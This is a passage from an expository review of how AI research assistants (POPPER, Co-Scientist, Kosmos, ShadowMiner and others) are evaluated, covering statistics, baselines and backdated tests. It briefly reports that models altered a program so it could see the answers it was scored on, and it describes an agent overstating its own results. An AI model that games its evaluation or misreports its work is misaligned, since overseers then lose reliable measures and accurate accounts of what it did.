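These gains could have come simply from trying many ideas. Si and colleagues tested this on the speed task with a control similar to neutral revision in the criticism experiments. They let GPT-5 write up to 240 ideas without seeing any results, and compared them with the first 240 from the guided search. The guided search did significantly better from its second batch onwards, so earlier results did help the model write better ideas. This is stronger evidence than most of the revision experiments offer, though it covers only one model on one task.

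The runs also show that plausible ideas often fail when tested. Si and colleagues divided each model's ideas for the maths task into new algorithms and adjustments to existing settings, which gave six groups. Five of these had an average accuracy below the 48.0% of the unmodified starting program. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested identifying the words that had contributed most to a correct answer and strengthening the training on them. This sounds sensible, but it scored 45.2%.

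#### When a run misleads

A crash is weak evidence against an idea, so it belongs in the "redesign" box. On the maths task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran to completion when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote the code. A system that treated every crash of GPT-5's code as a refutation would have rejected at least half of the testable ideas.

A good score can also be misleading. Several times during early development, models altered the program so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. In response, Si and colleagues fixed the evaluation settings and moved the scoring code for the maths task to a file the system could not change. Running a program counts as an external check only if the model being tested cannot alter the measurement.

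Even when scores are obtained honestly, the top score among 500 ideas tends to overstate how good that idea is, for the reason given in the previous section. The maths result is the highest accuracy on the same problems the search used to choose among ideas, so the system's lead of 0.6 points over the best student may not be real. Si and colleagues also say they didn't test whether the winning ideas work on other datasets or larger models.

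A successful run also does not show that an idea is new. Several of the models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. Rediscovering these ideas is impressive, but a researcher would have been wrong to publish any of them as original.

#### How training narrowed the ideas

Si and colleagues then used the scores to train a model, Qwen3-30B, through reinforcement learning. The reward was the idea's score, or zero if its code failed. The average score rose on both tasks, going from 25.3% to 34.3% on the maths task after 40 rounds of training. The best score in each round fluctuated without improving.

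The model had learned to propose safe, simple ideas. At the start of training on the speed task, 51 of its 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard component with another, and averaging several saved copies of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model's reasoning before each idea also got much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so the training discouraged them.

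The rise in average reward on the speed task, from 0.194 to 0.246, may mean little. The reward is 1 divided by the trained model's error, and the starting program would earn about 0.307. Increasing the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would have produced the same gain, even if every working idea had only matched the starting program.

Improving the average score is the wrong goal for someone who wants one breakthrough. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts, but they saw no clear benefit in the first rounds and stopped. In their guided search, they left the model unchanged and told it to spend part of each round on ideas unlike the earlier ones. That is probably the safer choice for now. A developer who trains the model on results should track the best score and the number of distinct ideas as well as the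 average.

### Testing a hypothesis against existing data

Most scientific hypotheses have no built-in score. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses stated in ordinary language against existing datasets. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper and follows his advice to look for evidence that could prove an idea wrong.

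POPPER sets out to refute the null hypothesis, which is the claim that the proposed effect doesn't exist. Each round has four steps:

1. One LLM agent chooses a consequence to test, a pattern that should not appear in the data if the hypothesis is false. It sees the names of the tables and columns but none of the data, so it can't pick a test because it already knows the result.
2. A relevance checker, also an LLM, judges whether the test really bears on the hypothesis. If not, the first agent has to propose another.
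3. A second agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.
4. A formula converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product is high enough, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it continues until it reaches a fixed number of tests.

The conversion matters because an agent that can keep testing will eventually get a significant result by chance. If it ran up to five independent tests of a false hypothesis and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, it would wrongly accept the hypothesis 23% of the time.

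#### How e-values work

An e-value is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis, with odds set so that the payout averages no more than £1 if the null hypothesis is true. Multiplying e-values is like betting the whole payout from each test on the next. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 this way is at most one in 20. For an error rate of α, the tester therefore rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, and can stop testing at any point without raising the error rate above α.

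POPPER converts a p-value with the formula

e = κ · p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published example fits κ = 0.5, which gives

e = 0.5 / √p

Suppose three old trials gave people with Raynaud's syndrome either fish oil or a dummy pill at random. One recorded the number of attacks, another their length, and the third how quickly cold fingers warmed up again. If fish oil did nothing for the syndrome, none of the three should show a difference between the groups. Suppose they do:

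| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Length of attacks | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Time to warm up | 0.0225 | 3.33 | 41.7 |

The product passes 20, the limit for a 5% error rate, after the third test. With a 10% error rate the limit would be 10, and the tester could have stopped after the second.

The method is strict, since a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach an e-value of 20 on its own. A weak test, with a p-value above 0.25, gives an e-value below 1 and lowers the combined e-value.

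In a real run, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The first test looked for physical contact between the relevant proteins and found nothing (p = 1, so e = 0.5). The second found that the activity of ZAP70 and of related genes rose and fell together across tissues (p = 0.0088), which brought the product to 2.67. A third test returned no result. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to traits of the immune system (p = 0.00047), and the product reached 30.78. (The three reported p-values alone would give about 61. The published total fits if the test without a result also counted as 0.5, which would make POPPER more cautious.)

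#### A badly chosen test

The guarantee holds only if the test has no effect to find when the hypothesis is false. Suppose the agent tests whether fish oil lowers the level of fat in the blood and gets a p-value of 0.0001. The e-value is 50, so this one test is enough to validate the claim that fish oil relieves Raynaud's syndrome. But fish oil could lower blood fat without relieving Raynaud's, so the claim doesn't follow, even though the calculation is correct.

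Less obvious mistakes have the same effect. The agent might test whether fish oil lowers blood viscosity, but that is only a premise of the hypothesis, and it can be true even if the hypothesis is false. Or the agent might compare patients who chose to take fish oil with patients who didn't. If those who took it also smoke less, they may have fewer attacks for that reason. A test can count towards the total only if a false hypothesis should fail it.

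Huang and colleagues measured the effect of bad tests by removing the relevance checker. They used 86 published findings from six fields (a benchmark called DiscoveryBench) and two sets of 20 hypotheses about genes that regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signal. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data so that any real connection disappeared. The aim was to validate no more than 10% of these. Power is the share of true hypotheses that the system validated. All figures are percentages:

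| Version | Error: DiscoveryBench | Error: interleukin-2 | Error: interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | Power: interleukin-2 | Power: interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 71.7 |
| Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 65.0 |

POPPER stayed close to its 10% false-positive target and found around 60% of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance checker, it validated about a third of the false hypotheses about genes, even though it calculated e-values the same way. That version also found more of the true hypotheses, but this is no advantage, because a system that accepts irrelevant evidence will validate more hypotheses whether they are true or false. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, also exceeded the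 target on all three sets. It assumes that the tests are independent and doesn't allow for stopping early.

The relevance checker is itself a language model, so POPPER is only partly an external check. In a sample of 90 proposed tests, the checker rated about 85% as strongly relevant, while human annotators rated 77% that way. POPPER's results also depend heavily on the model it uses. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. With OpenAI's o1, it validated only 3.1%, but its power fell to 33.6%. All the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably choose better tests.

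An analysis of 128 failed runs found only one in which the agent had made up data or results. The most common errors were misreading a p-value (36%), choosing a test too weak to be conclusive (28%) and choosing a test that didn't follow from the hypothesis (17%). Preventing fabrication is therefore only a small part of making such a system reliable.

Nine computational biologists did the same task on 18 of the interleukin-2 hypotheses, nine true and nine false. Their error rate and power were similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster. The sample is too small to reveal a moderate difference in accuracy.

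POPPER's guarantee requires that the data played no part in training the LLM, an assumption that looks weaker in ordinary use than in the benchmark. POPPER's biological data come from well-known public collections, and the LLM may have read papers that report what is in them. Shuffling the columns removed this problem for the false hypotheses in the benchmark, but a scientist who runs POPPER on the original data does not have that protection. New or private data would be safer.

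#### Why most validated hypotheses could still be false

An error rate of 10% means that POPPER would validate 10% of the false hypotheses it tests. The share of validated hypotheses that are false also depends on how many of the proposed hypotheses are true. If an assistant proposed 100 hypotheses and ten were true, POPPER, with a power of 60%, would validate six true hypotheses and nine false ones, so 60% of the validated hypotheses would be false. If half of the proposals were true, that share would be only about 14%.

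Huang and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where every proposed hypothesis is false, every discovery is false too. They suggest two corrections for long lists of hypotheses but haven't tested either with POPPER. The first divides the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, this raises the e-value needed to accept one from 10 to 1,000. The second, e-BH, limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. With 100 hypotheses and a permitted share of 10%, it would accept the top ten if each had an e-value of at least 100.

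Failing the test doesn't refute a hypothesis either. In the example, four of the 85 hypotheses that fail would be true. POPPER's negative verdict means "not validated", so the system should send a promising hypothesis back with a request for better data instead of deleting it.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Laboratory experiments test claims that no existing dataset can settle, but they are slow, so each project tests only a handful. Co-Scientist's best-known results concern acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from its top 30. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

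The experts chose drugs that act on several processes involved in the disease, and they gave weight to earlier laboratory evidence, which makes the successes less surprising. In an earlier trial, binimetinib on its own had shown limited benefit for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted other drugs. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. An experiment on cells can't test that suggestion.

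Cerivastatin and pravastatin are both statins, so the result counts against the broad hypothesis that any statin would work. The next round could narrow the hypothesis further by testing what cerivastatin does that pravastatin doesn't.

A second experiment was harder. The system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and experts picked three. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect, but KIRA6 did better. Gottweis and colleagues measured the concentration that halved the growth of each type of cell, where a lower number means a stronger effect:

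| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

They emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells, so a dose might harm the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But the control cells were more sensitive than HL-60 and MOLM-13, so a dose that halved the growth of those two would harm the control cells more. The finding supports a narrower hypothesis, that KIRA6 may work against leukaemias that resemble KG-1a. Testing this properly would require other cells of that kind.

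The published curves for the two unsuccessful drugs come from MOLM-13, the cells on which KIRA6 was also weakest, so failure there doesn't rule out an effect on KG-1a. Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea of using KIRA6 as moderately new, because earlier researchers had studied the drug's target in this leukaemia but not the drug itself.

Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five had a stronger effect in MOLM-13 cells than the drugs' separate effects would predict, and three did in KG-1a cells. Only two did so in both, so a combination's success may depend on the type of leukaemia.

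Three successes out of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and one out of three is compatible with an even wider range. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many of five cancer drugs would have worked if the oncologists had chosen them without Co-Scientist, or if they had been drawn at random. So the experiments show that the system can propose active drugs, but not that it improves the odds of finding one.

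### Liver fibrosis and a small comparison

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did include a comparison. Fibrosis is scarring that builds up when an injured liver produces too much collagen. The researchers grew tiny liver-like tissues, called organoids, from human stem cells. The collagen-producing cells glow, so a microscope can track scarring over several weeks. They triggered scarring with a signalling protein and added a drug at the same time.

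Researchers asked Co-Scientist about epigenomic changes, which alter how active genes are without changing the DNA sequence. Experts selected three proteins from its leading suggestions as targets: HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1. The HDAC inhibitor vorinostat and three BRD4 inhibitors blocked scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 inhibitor didn't reduce scarring and was toxic. Vorinostat is already approved as a cancer treatment.

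For comparison, one of the scientists read the literature and picked two other epigenomic targets. Inhibitors of one had already reduced liver fibrosis in mice, but drugs against both targets failed in the organoids.

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets succeeded and neither of the two human-chosen targets did. This favours Co-Scientist, but if two of the five targets were going to succeed regardless of who chose them, there would be a 30% chance that both were on its list. The human choices also came from one person, while experts had already filtered the system's suggestions. Still, comparing the system's ideas with human choices is much more useful than testing the system's ideas alone, and Guan and colleagues needed only two extra drugs to do so.

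### A discovery the researchers had already made

In another test, the researchers knew the answer but had not published it. Some stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. It was unclear how they spread between the many bacterial species in which they are found. Gottweis and colleagues report that Co-Scientist, given only brief background information, took two days to propose an explanation. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use tails from a range of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so different tails would let cf-PICIs enter different species. The researchers had already reached the same conclusion through their own experiments.

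Earlier papers contained strong hints of the answer. In 2023, the same laboratory reported that cf-PICIs make their own shells but take their tails from phages. Anyone who knew this was one step away from suggesting that the tails come from phages of different species. That step still had value, and the experiments show that the hypothesis was right. But the system filled a gap between published findings, much as Swanson did, rather than producing the answer from almost nothing.

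The scientists also chose a question that they knew had a clear answer. This makes the result easy to score, but researchers usually don't know in advance whether a question has a clear answer. We also can't infer from one success how often the system would find the answers to other questions.

### Robin and Anthropic's enzymes

People interpreted the results of Co-Scientist's experiments, whereas FutureHouse's Robin analyses the data itself and uses them to choose the next experiment. In 2025, its developers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested looking for drugs that help a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and human scientists did the laboratory work. One of its candidates, the existing eye drug ripasudil, increased this clearing in cultured cells, but only a trial could show whether it preserves sight.

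In September 2026, Anthropic instead let agents look for something odd without a specific hypothesis. Researchers prompted around 950 agents to search an enormous DNA database, according to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), describes the scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction".

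Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that they chose the agents' subject, reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), as a test case. The agents surveyed these enzymes and the DNA around them across 1.9 billion protein clusters. One of the leading candidates was a family found in very large phages, beside a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 letters long. The agents spotted the repeats by examining the DNA sequences directly. People performed all the laboratory work, according to the company, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

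The experiments showed that the repeats are highly active while a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that they appear as separate units. Yoon and colleagues think this suggests that a set of different RNAs directs the enzyme, which would make the system loosely similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The evidence supports the existence of the pattern, but the hypothesis about its function remains open because nobody yet knows what the enzyme does.

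The novelty of the agents' finding is in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist objected, saying that he and his colleagues had told Claude about their own research and that the finding matched it. According to Bot Mutiny, the team had been studying the enzymes for four years. This doesn't establish that the agents learned anything from those conversations, but it does show a limit of every novelty check in the previous sections, because a literature search can't find unpublished work.

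The preprint's abstract describes no comparison with human experts or a conventional search program on the same database. Such programs look for features specified in advance, so agents may well notice things the programs miss. A direct comparison would show how often this happens, and how many of the agents' other leads are dull or wrong.

### Adding a comparison group

Testing drugs on cells is cheap enough to allow a proper comparison. A laboratory could mix the assistant's top candidates with the same number of drugs that specialists chose without it, and a third set drawn at random from the same list. The people who run the tests and read the results shouldn't know how each drug was chosen. Experts should screen all three sets in the same way, or not at all.

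The groups can be fairly small if the assistant is as good as its supporters hope. An experiment needs about 23 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 20%, but nearly 300 in each if the rates are 30% and 20%. A laboratory that can run only five or ten tests can still reserve a few for drugs from the other two sets and publish every result, including the failures, so that others can combine them with their own.

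## Measuring whether the whole loop works

A laboratory can compare the drugs an assistant proposes with drugs that specialists chose without it. Testing whether the whole loop reduces hallucination also requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result.

### Giving the loop a fair rival

Suppose a developer reports that a loop cuts the share of unsupported claims in its hypotheses from 30% to 18%. The loop makes 20 model calls per question, while the 30% comes from a single draft. Two more versions would show where the improvement comes from (all the figures here are invented):

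| Version | Model calls per question | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1 | 30% |
| 20 separate drafts, keeping the best-supported one | 20 | 21% |
| The loop with neutral revision in place of criticism | 20 | 20% |
| The full loop | 20 | 18% |

Writing 20 drafts and keeping the best would have achieved nine of the 12 points, and criticism adds only two points over neutral revision. Without the second row, a reader would credit the loop with gains that come from extra attempts, and without the third, they would credit the critic with gains that come from rewriting. The second mistake is a real risk because neutral revision alone produced at least half as much change as feedback did in Aguilar Martín's main experiment with GPT-4o.

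A comparison at equal computation has to count searches, judging and discarded drafts. Money or tokens spent is a better measure than the number of calls, because a call that reads 30 papers uses far more of both than one that reads none. Small differences also take a lot of data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 21% and 18%, the developer needs about 2,700 claims from each version, and more in practice, because claims in the same hypothesis tend to fail together.

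Choi compared two versions of ShadowMiner, the system that proposes hypotheses from gaps in a knowledge graph, using the same number of model calls for each. In one version, the model wrote hypotheses in separate calls. In the other, the calls ran in sequence, and from the second call on the model saw the problems already proposed and had to suggest something clearly different. Later papers matched 12 of the 31 hypotheses from the separate calls and 5 of the 24 from the sequential ones. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.155), but the sequential calls also took up to 1.8 times as long and produced more duplicates, despite the instruction to differ.

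A simple method can be hard to beat. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín gave a model only the titles it had already proposed and asked it for something new. LLM judges rated its proposals as more novel than those from every method that searched an embedding map for gaps, although his own blind ratings agreed only weakly with theirs.

A loop can also raise its score without improving its hypotheses. If the model that criticises the drafts also marks the final hypotheses, the drafts will shift towards whatever that model scores highly. The final marks should therefore come from a judge that took no part in the loop, preferably people who don't know which version of the system produced each hypothesis. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) points out that LLM judges vary a good deal from task to task and need validation against human annotations, so even an outside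 model's marks should be checked against a sample of human marks. Every version of the system also needs the same claim checker, because checkers differ considerably in what they label unsupported.

A cut-off date for the literature prevents a different error, in which the system finds or remembers the answer that it seems to predict. The dates have to satisfy

date of answer > max(end of training data, end of searchable literature)

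where the date of the answer is the day the finding first became public. A journal's publication date can be months too late, because the preprint may have been online all along.

Support, novelty and truth need separate scores, because in a combined score a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Suppose the full loop in the example reaches 18% by replacing unusual hypotheses with ones already in review articles. Its claims would be better supported but its ideas would be less new, and the average of the two scores might well go up.

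### ShadowMiner's backdated test

Truth is the hardest of the three to score because few hypotheses are ever tested experimentally. A backdated test is an easier but partial substitute. Choi set a cutoff of 1 January 2026 and had ShadowMiner write 103 hypotheses on nine AI topics from earlier literature. ShadowMiner wrote them with GLM-4.7, a model released ten days before the cutoff, which therefore cannot have trained on papers from 2026.

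For each hypothesis, a search looked for papers from the following nine months or so. OpenAI's o3 then read the titles and abstracts of up to five of them and judged whether any took the same core approach to the same problem. It judged each paper three times, and the majority verdict counted. By this measure 40 of the 103 hypotheses matched a later paper, but the figure depends heavily on how one counts:

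| Which matches count | Matches | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 39% |
| All except one misdated paper | 39 | 38% |
| Only those with a paper on arXiv | 27 | 26% |
| Only those that GPT-5 confirmed | 18 | 17% |

The misdated paper was in the database twice, and the second entry had a wrong date that put it after the cut-off. The arXiv count is stricter because arXiv records when a paper first became public, while the other databases give journal or proceedings dates. The arXiv count is also a minimum, because Choi did not check whether the other 13 hypotheses also matched an arXiv paper.

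The last row comes from a second judge, GPT-5, which assessed the 40 pairs without o3's verdicts. It confirmed 18 of the 33 pairs on which o3 had been unanimous and none of the seven on which o3 had been divided. GPT-5 was not given the pairs that o3 had rejected, so this check could only lower the count. No human has labelled the pairs, and nobody knows which model is right about the 22 in dispute.

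To measure how often o3 reports false matches, Choi also gave it each hypothesis with papers from an unrelated topic. It reported one match in 103, which may be a real overlap because both texts were about filtering out unreliable search results. This rules out gross errors, but the test is easy. It is harder to decide whether two approaches to the same problem are really the same, and on those pairs the second judge disagreed more than half the time.

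The rate also varied by topic, from 2 of 12 hypotheses on efficient inference to 8 of 12 on multimodal models. Allowing for this variation, Choi estimates that the overall rate is between 28% and 50%. This range doesn't account for possible errors by the judge.

When he moved the cut-off back to June 2024 and generated new hypotheses, 44 of 87 (51%) matched. This higher rate does not show how much was foresight, because GLM-4.7 may have trained on many of the matching papers, and there were 27 months of papers to match instead of nine.

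#### What a match is worth

The test didn't compare the system with any other, so it is hard to say whether 39% is good. A system that proposed more of what a field did last year might get a similar score. Aguilar Martín divided embedding maps of computer-science papers, patents and video games into regions and tried to forecast which would grow fastest. The share of recent items in a region predicted growth well, with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.92. Scores that measured how empty a region was had AUCs between 0.30 and 0.66. Growth in a region is a much looser target than a specific hypothesis, but the result suggests that following the trend could work as well as looking for gaps.

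Many of the matches were also not clearly new. ShadowMiner's own panel of judges had labelled 14 of the 40 matched hypotheses as already published, 25 as new and one as unclear. So about a quarter of the 103 hypotheses were both new, in the panel's opinion, and later taken up by somebody. (Those labels are unstable, as the section on novelty explained.)

A match doesn't show that a hypothesis is true, either, because o3 checked whether a paper tried the same approach, not whether it worked. If an assistant had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome and a later trial found no effect, the trial would still count as a match.

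A missing match doesn't refute a hypothesis either. The search may have missed the paper, since o3 read at most five for each hypothesis. Nine months is also very short. A doctor who began planning a trial the week they read Swanson's paper would probably not have published the result by then. The idea might be too expensive to test, or researchers might have published it in a field that the database does not cover. Someone may also have tried it, found nothing and never written it up. Only this last case is evidence against the hypothesis, and the test can't distinguish it from the others.

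ShadowMiner's self-scores did not help predict which hypotheses would match. Each hypothesis had an overall score out of 5, and Choi compared the averages for matched and unmatched hypotheses within each topic. The matched hypotheses' average ranged from 0.38 points higher to 0.18 points lower. With about 11 hypotheses per topic, a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed. But no consistent pattern appeared even though one of the three scoring models may have been trained on some of the later papers, which should have made the scores better at predicting matches.

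### HindSight and the value of a baseline

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, ran a backdated test that did include a rival. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 research ideas with retrieval, starting each from one paper, and 100 from nothing but the name of a topic. Both sets covered ten areas of AI. Jiang then compared them by embedding similarity with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. An idea's score is the highest value, among the papers it matched, of

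0.6 · c + 0.4 · v

where c is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea with no match scores zero. An LLM judge from another model family also marked all the ideas out of ten:

| | With retrieval | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
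| LLM judge: overall quality | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| LLM judge: feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |
| LLM judge: novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The judge gave two sets of ideas almost the same rating for overall quality, although their results on the backdated test were very different. One idea, a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several agents, scored 8 out of 10 but matched no paper. Jiang thinks it was too broad to match a particular one.

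The 81% is not comparable with ShadowMiner's 39%, because a match here only means that two embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.96. Nearly all the similarities for AI papers fall between 0.91 and 0.98 with these embeddings, and at a threshold of 0.93 almost every idea matches something. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two sets well, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. Retrieval led at every threshold he tried.

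The score also favours ideas that match more papers, because the best of nine papers will usually score higher than the best of three. Ideas generated with retrieval matched nine papers on average, and those without it matched 3.3. A few very highly cited papers also set the top of the citation scale so high that c is close to zero for most of the rest. The median score with retrieval was 0.403, so the typical idea seems to have earned nearly all its points from one matching paper at a leading conference.

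The dates are also a problem. The searchable literature stopped in June 2023, but the model's training data ran until December 2023. The model could therefore have learned any "later" paper from the second half of 2023, though Jiang treats those six months as a safety margin. His example of a success, an idea for adapters that control image generators, matched IP-Adapter, a much-cited paper from August 2023. Both sets of ideas came from the same model, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the gap between them, though a starting paper on the right subject could have prompted the model to reproduce something it had learned. Counting only papers from 2024 onwards would have avoided the problem.

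Among the ideas generated with retrieval, those that the judge found more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be right, but a really original idea would also score low, because nothing similar would appear within 30 months. ShadowMiner's results are open to the same two explanations, and neither test can distinguish between them.

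### What happened when people carried the ideas out

Instead of waiting for later papers, evaluators can pay researchers to try the ideas. A Stanford group did this in two stages, both limited to research on prompting language models.

In the first stage, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 49 ideas from human experts with 49 from an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that the prose would not reveal their source. Across nearly 300 blind reviews, the assistant's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The assistant's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

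The study compared a selection from hundreds of machine ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. The assistant generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Each expert submitted one idea after an average of five and a half hours' work. Most had thought of it on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

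The reviewers did not agree much with each other. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with that split 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best LLM judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

The second stage tested what those opinions were worth. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, assigned 43 of the ideas at random to researchers, who spent about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another set of experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

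| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, these differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse in the end.

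Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had initially scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. That half-point difference explains only a small part of the fall of nearly 1.9 points.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers had more to judge after the experiments. Beforehand, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see the results and notice missing comparisons and high running costs. One AI idea had impressed reviewers by promising ratings from native speakers of several languages. The researcher replaced these with an LLM judge to save money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. In all, researchers replaced human evaluation this way in six AI ideas and no human ones, but excluding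 those six didn't change the conclusions.

The most worrying result for anyone building a ranking step is that scores before the experiments were only weakly related to scores afterwards. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well propose better methods. But a better idea generator won't fix the weak link between first impressions and results, because reviewers would still have the same limited information.

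### An audit of Kosmos's reports

Those two studies scored ideas, whereas an audit of Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, checked individual statements in finished reports. Kosmos starts from a research goal and a dataset and works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing the data and searching the literature. In an average run it reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its reports cites a paper or an analysis that Kosmos ran.

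Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to confirm or refute each one by their own analysis or literature search. The experts couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to reach their own answers instead of nodding through a plausible source. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

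| Type of statement | Accurate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations were much less reliable than the facts they were based on. With only 19 in the sample, the true rate could be from about 36% to 77%, but even the top of that range is below the other two figures. This failure is the "unsupported step in reasoning" from the list of five faults, and it occurred even though every sentence had a citation.

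One of Kosmos's successes shows how this happens. Given data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, it found the same pattern as the scientists who had collected them: the building blocks of DNA and RNA became scarcer while the finished units became more common. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material, and it also ruled out that they were making new units from scratch. Its numbers were right, but they could not support this second conclusion because the data contained only one set of levels per mouse. Mitchener and colleagues point out that settling the question would take measurements over time.

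A typical line of argument in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims. If a fifth are wrong, that is about five wrong claims per argument, and these are disproportionately the interpretations that readers will remember. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

The developers ran the audit themselves and chose the three reports, which they describe as representative. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it and asked again, which may have made some statements easier to confirm. A statement counted as accurate if the expert found support for it anywhere, whether or not the cited source was the right one, so the 82.1% is closer to a measure of truth than of citation quality.

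Mitchener and colleagues disclose that people helped shape at least one of the published Kosmos discoveries, on proteins in Alzheimer's disease. The team ran the system for 35 cycles but preferred the story that had emerged after eight. They wrote new titles and summaries for those earlier findings, and the final report was based on these. That discovery is therefore evidence about a scientist and Kosmos working together.

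### Errors in the write-up

Even a well-run test can lead to a false claim if the model misreports the result. Suppose an agent's new training method beats the standard one in two runs out of five, but the agent reports that the method reliably improves accuracy. The agent has hallucinated about its own experiment, and the literature checks would not catch this because the evidence is in the run logs.

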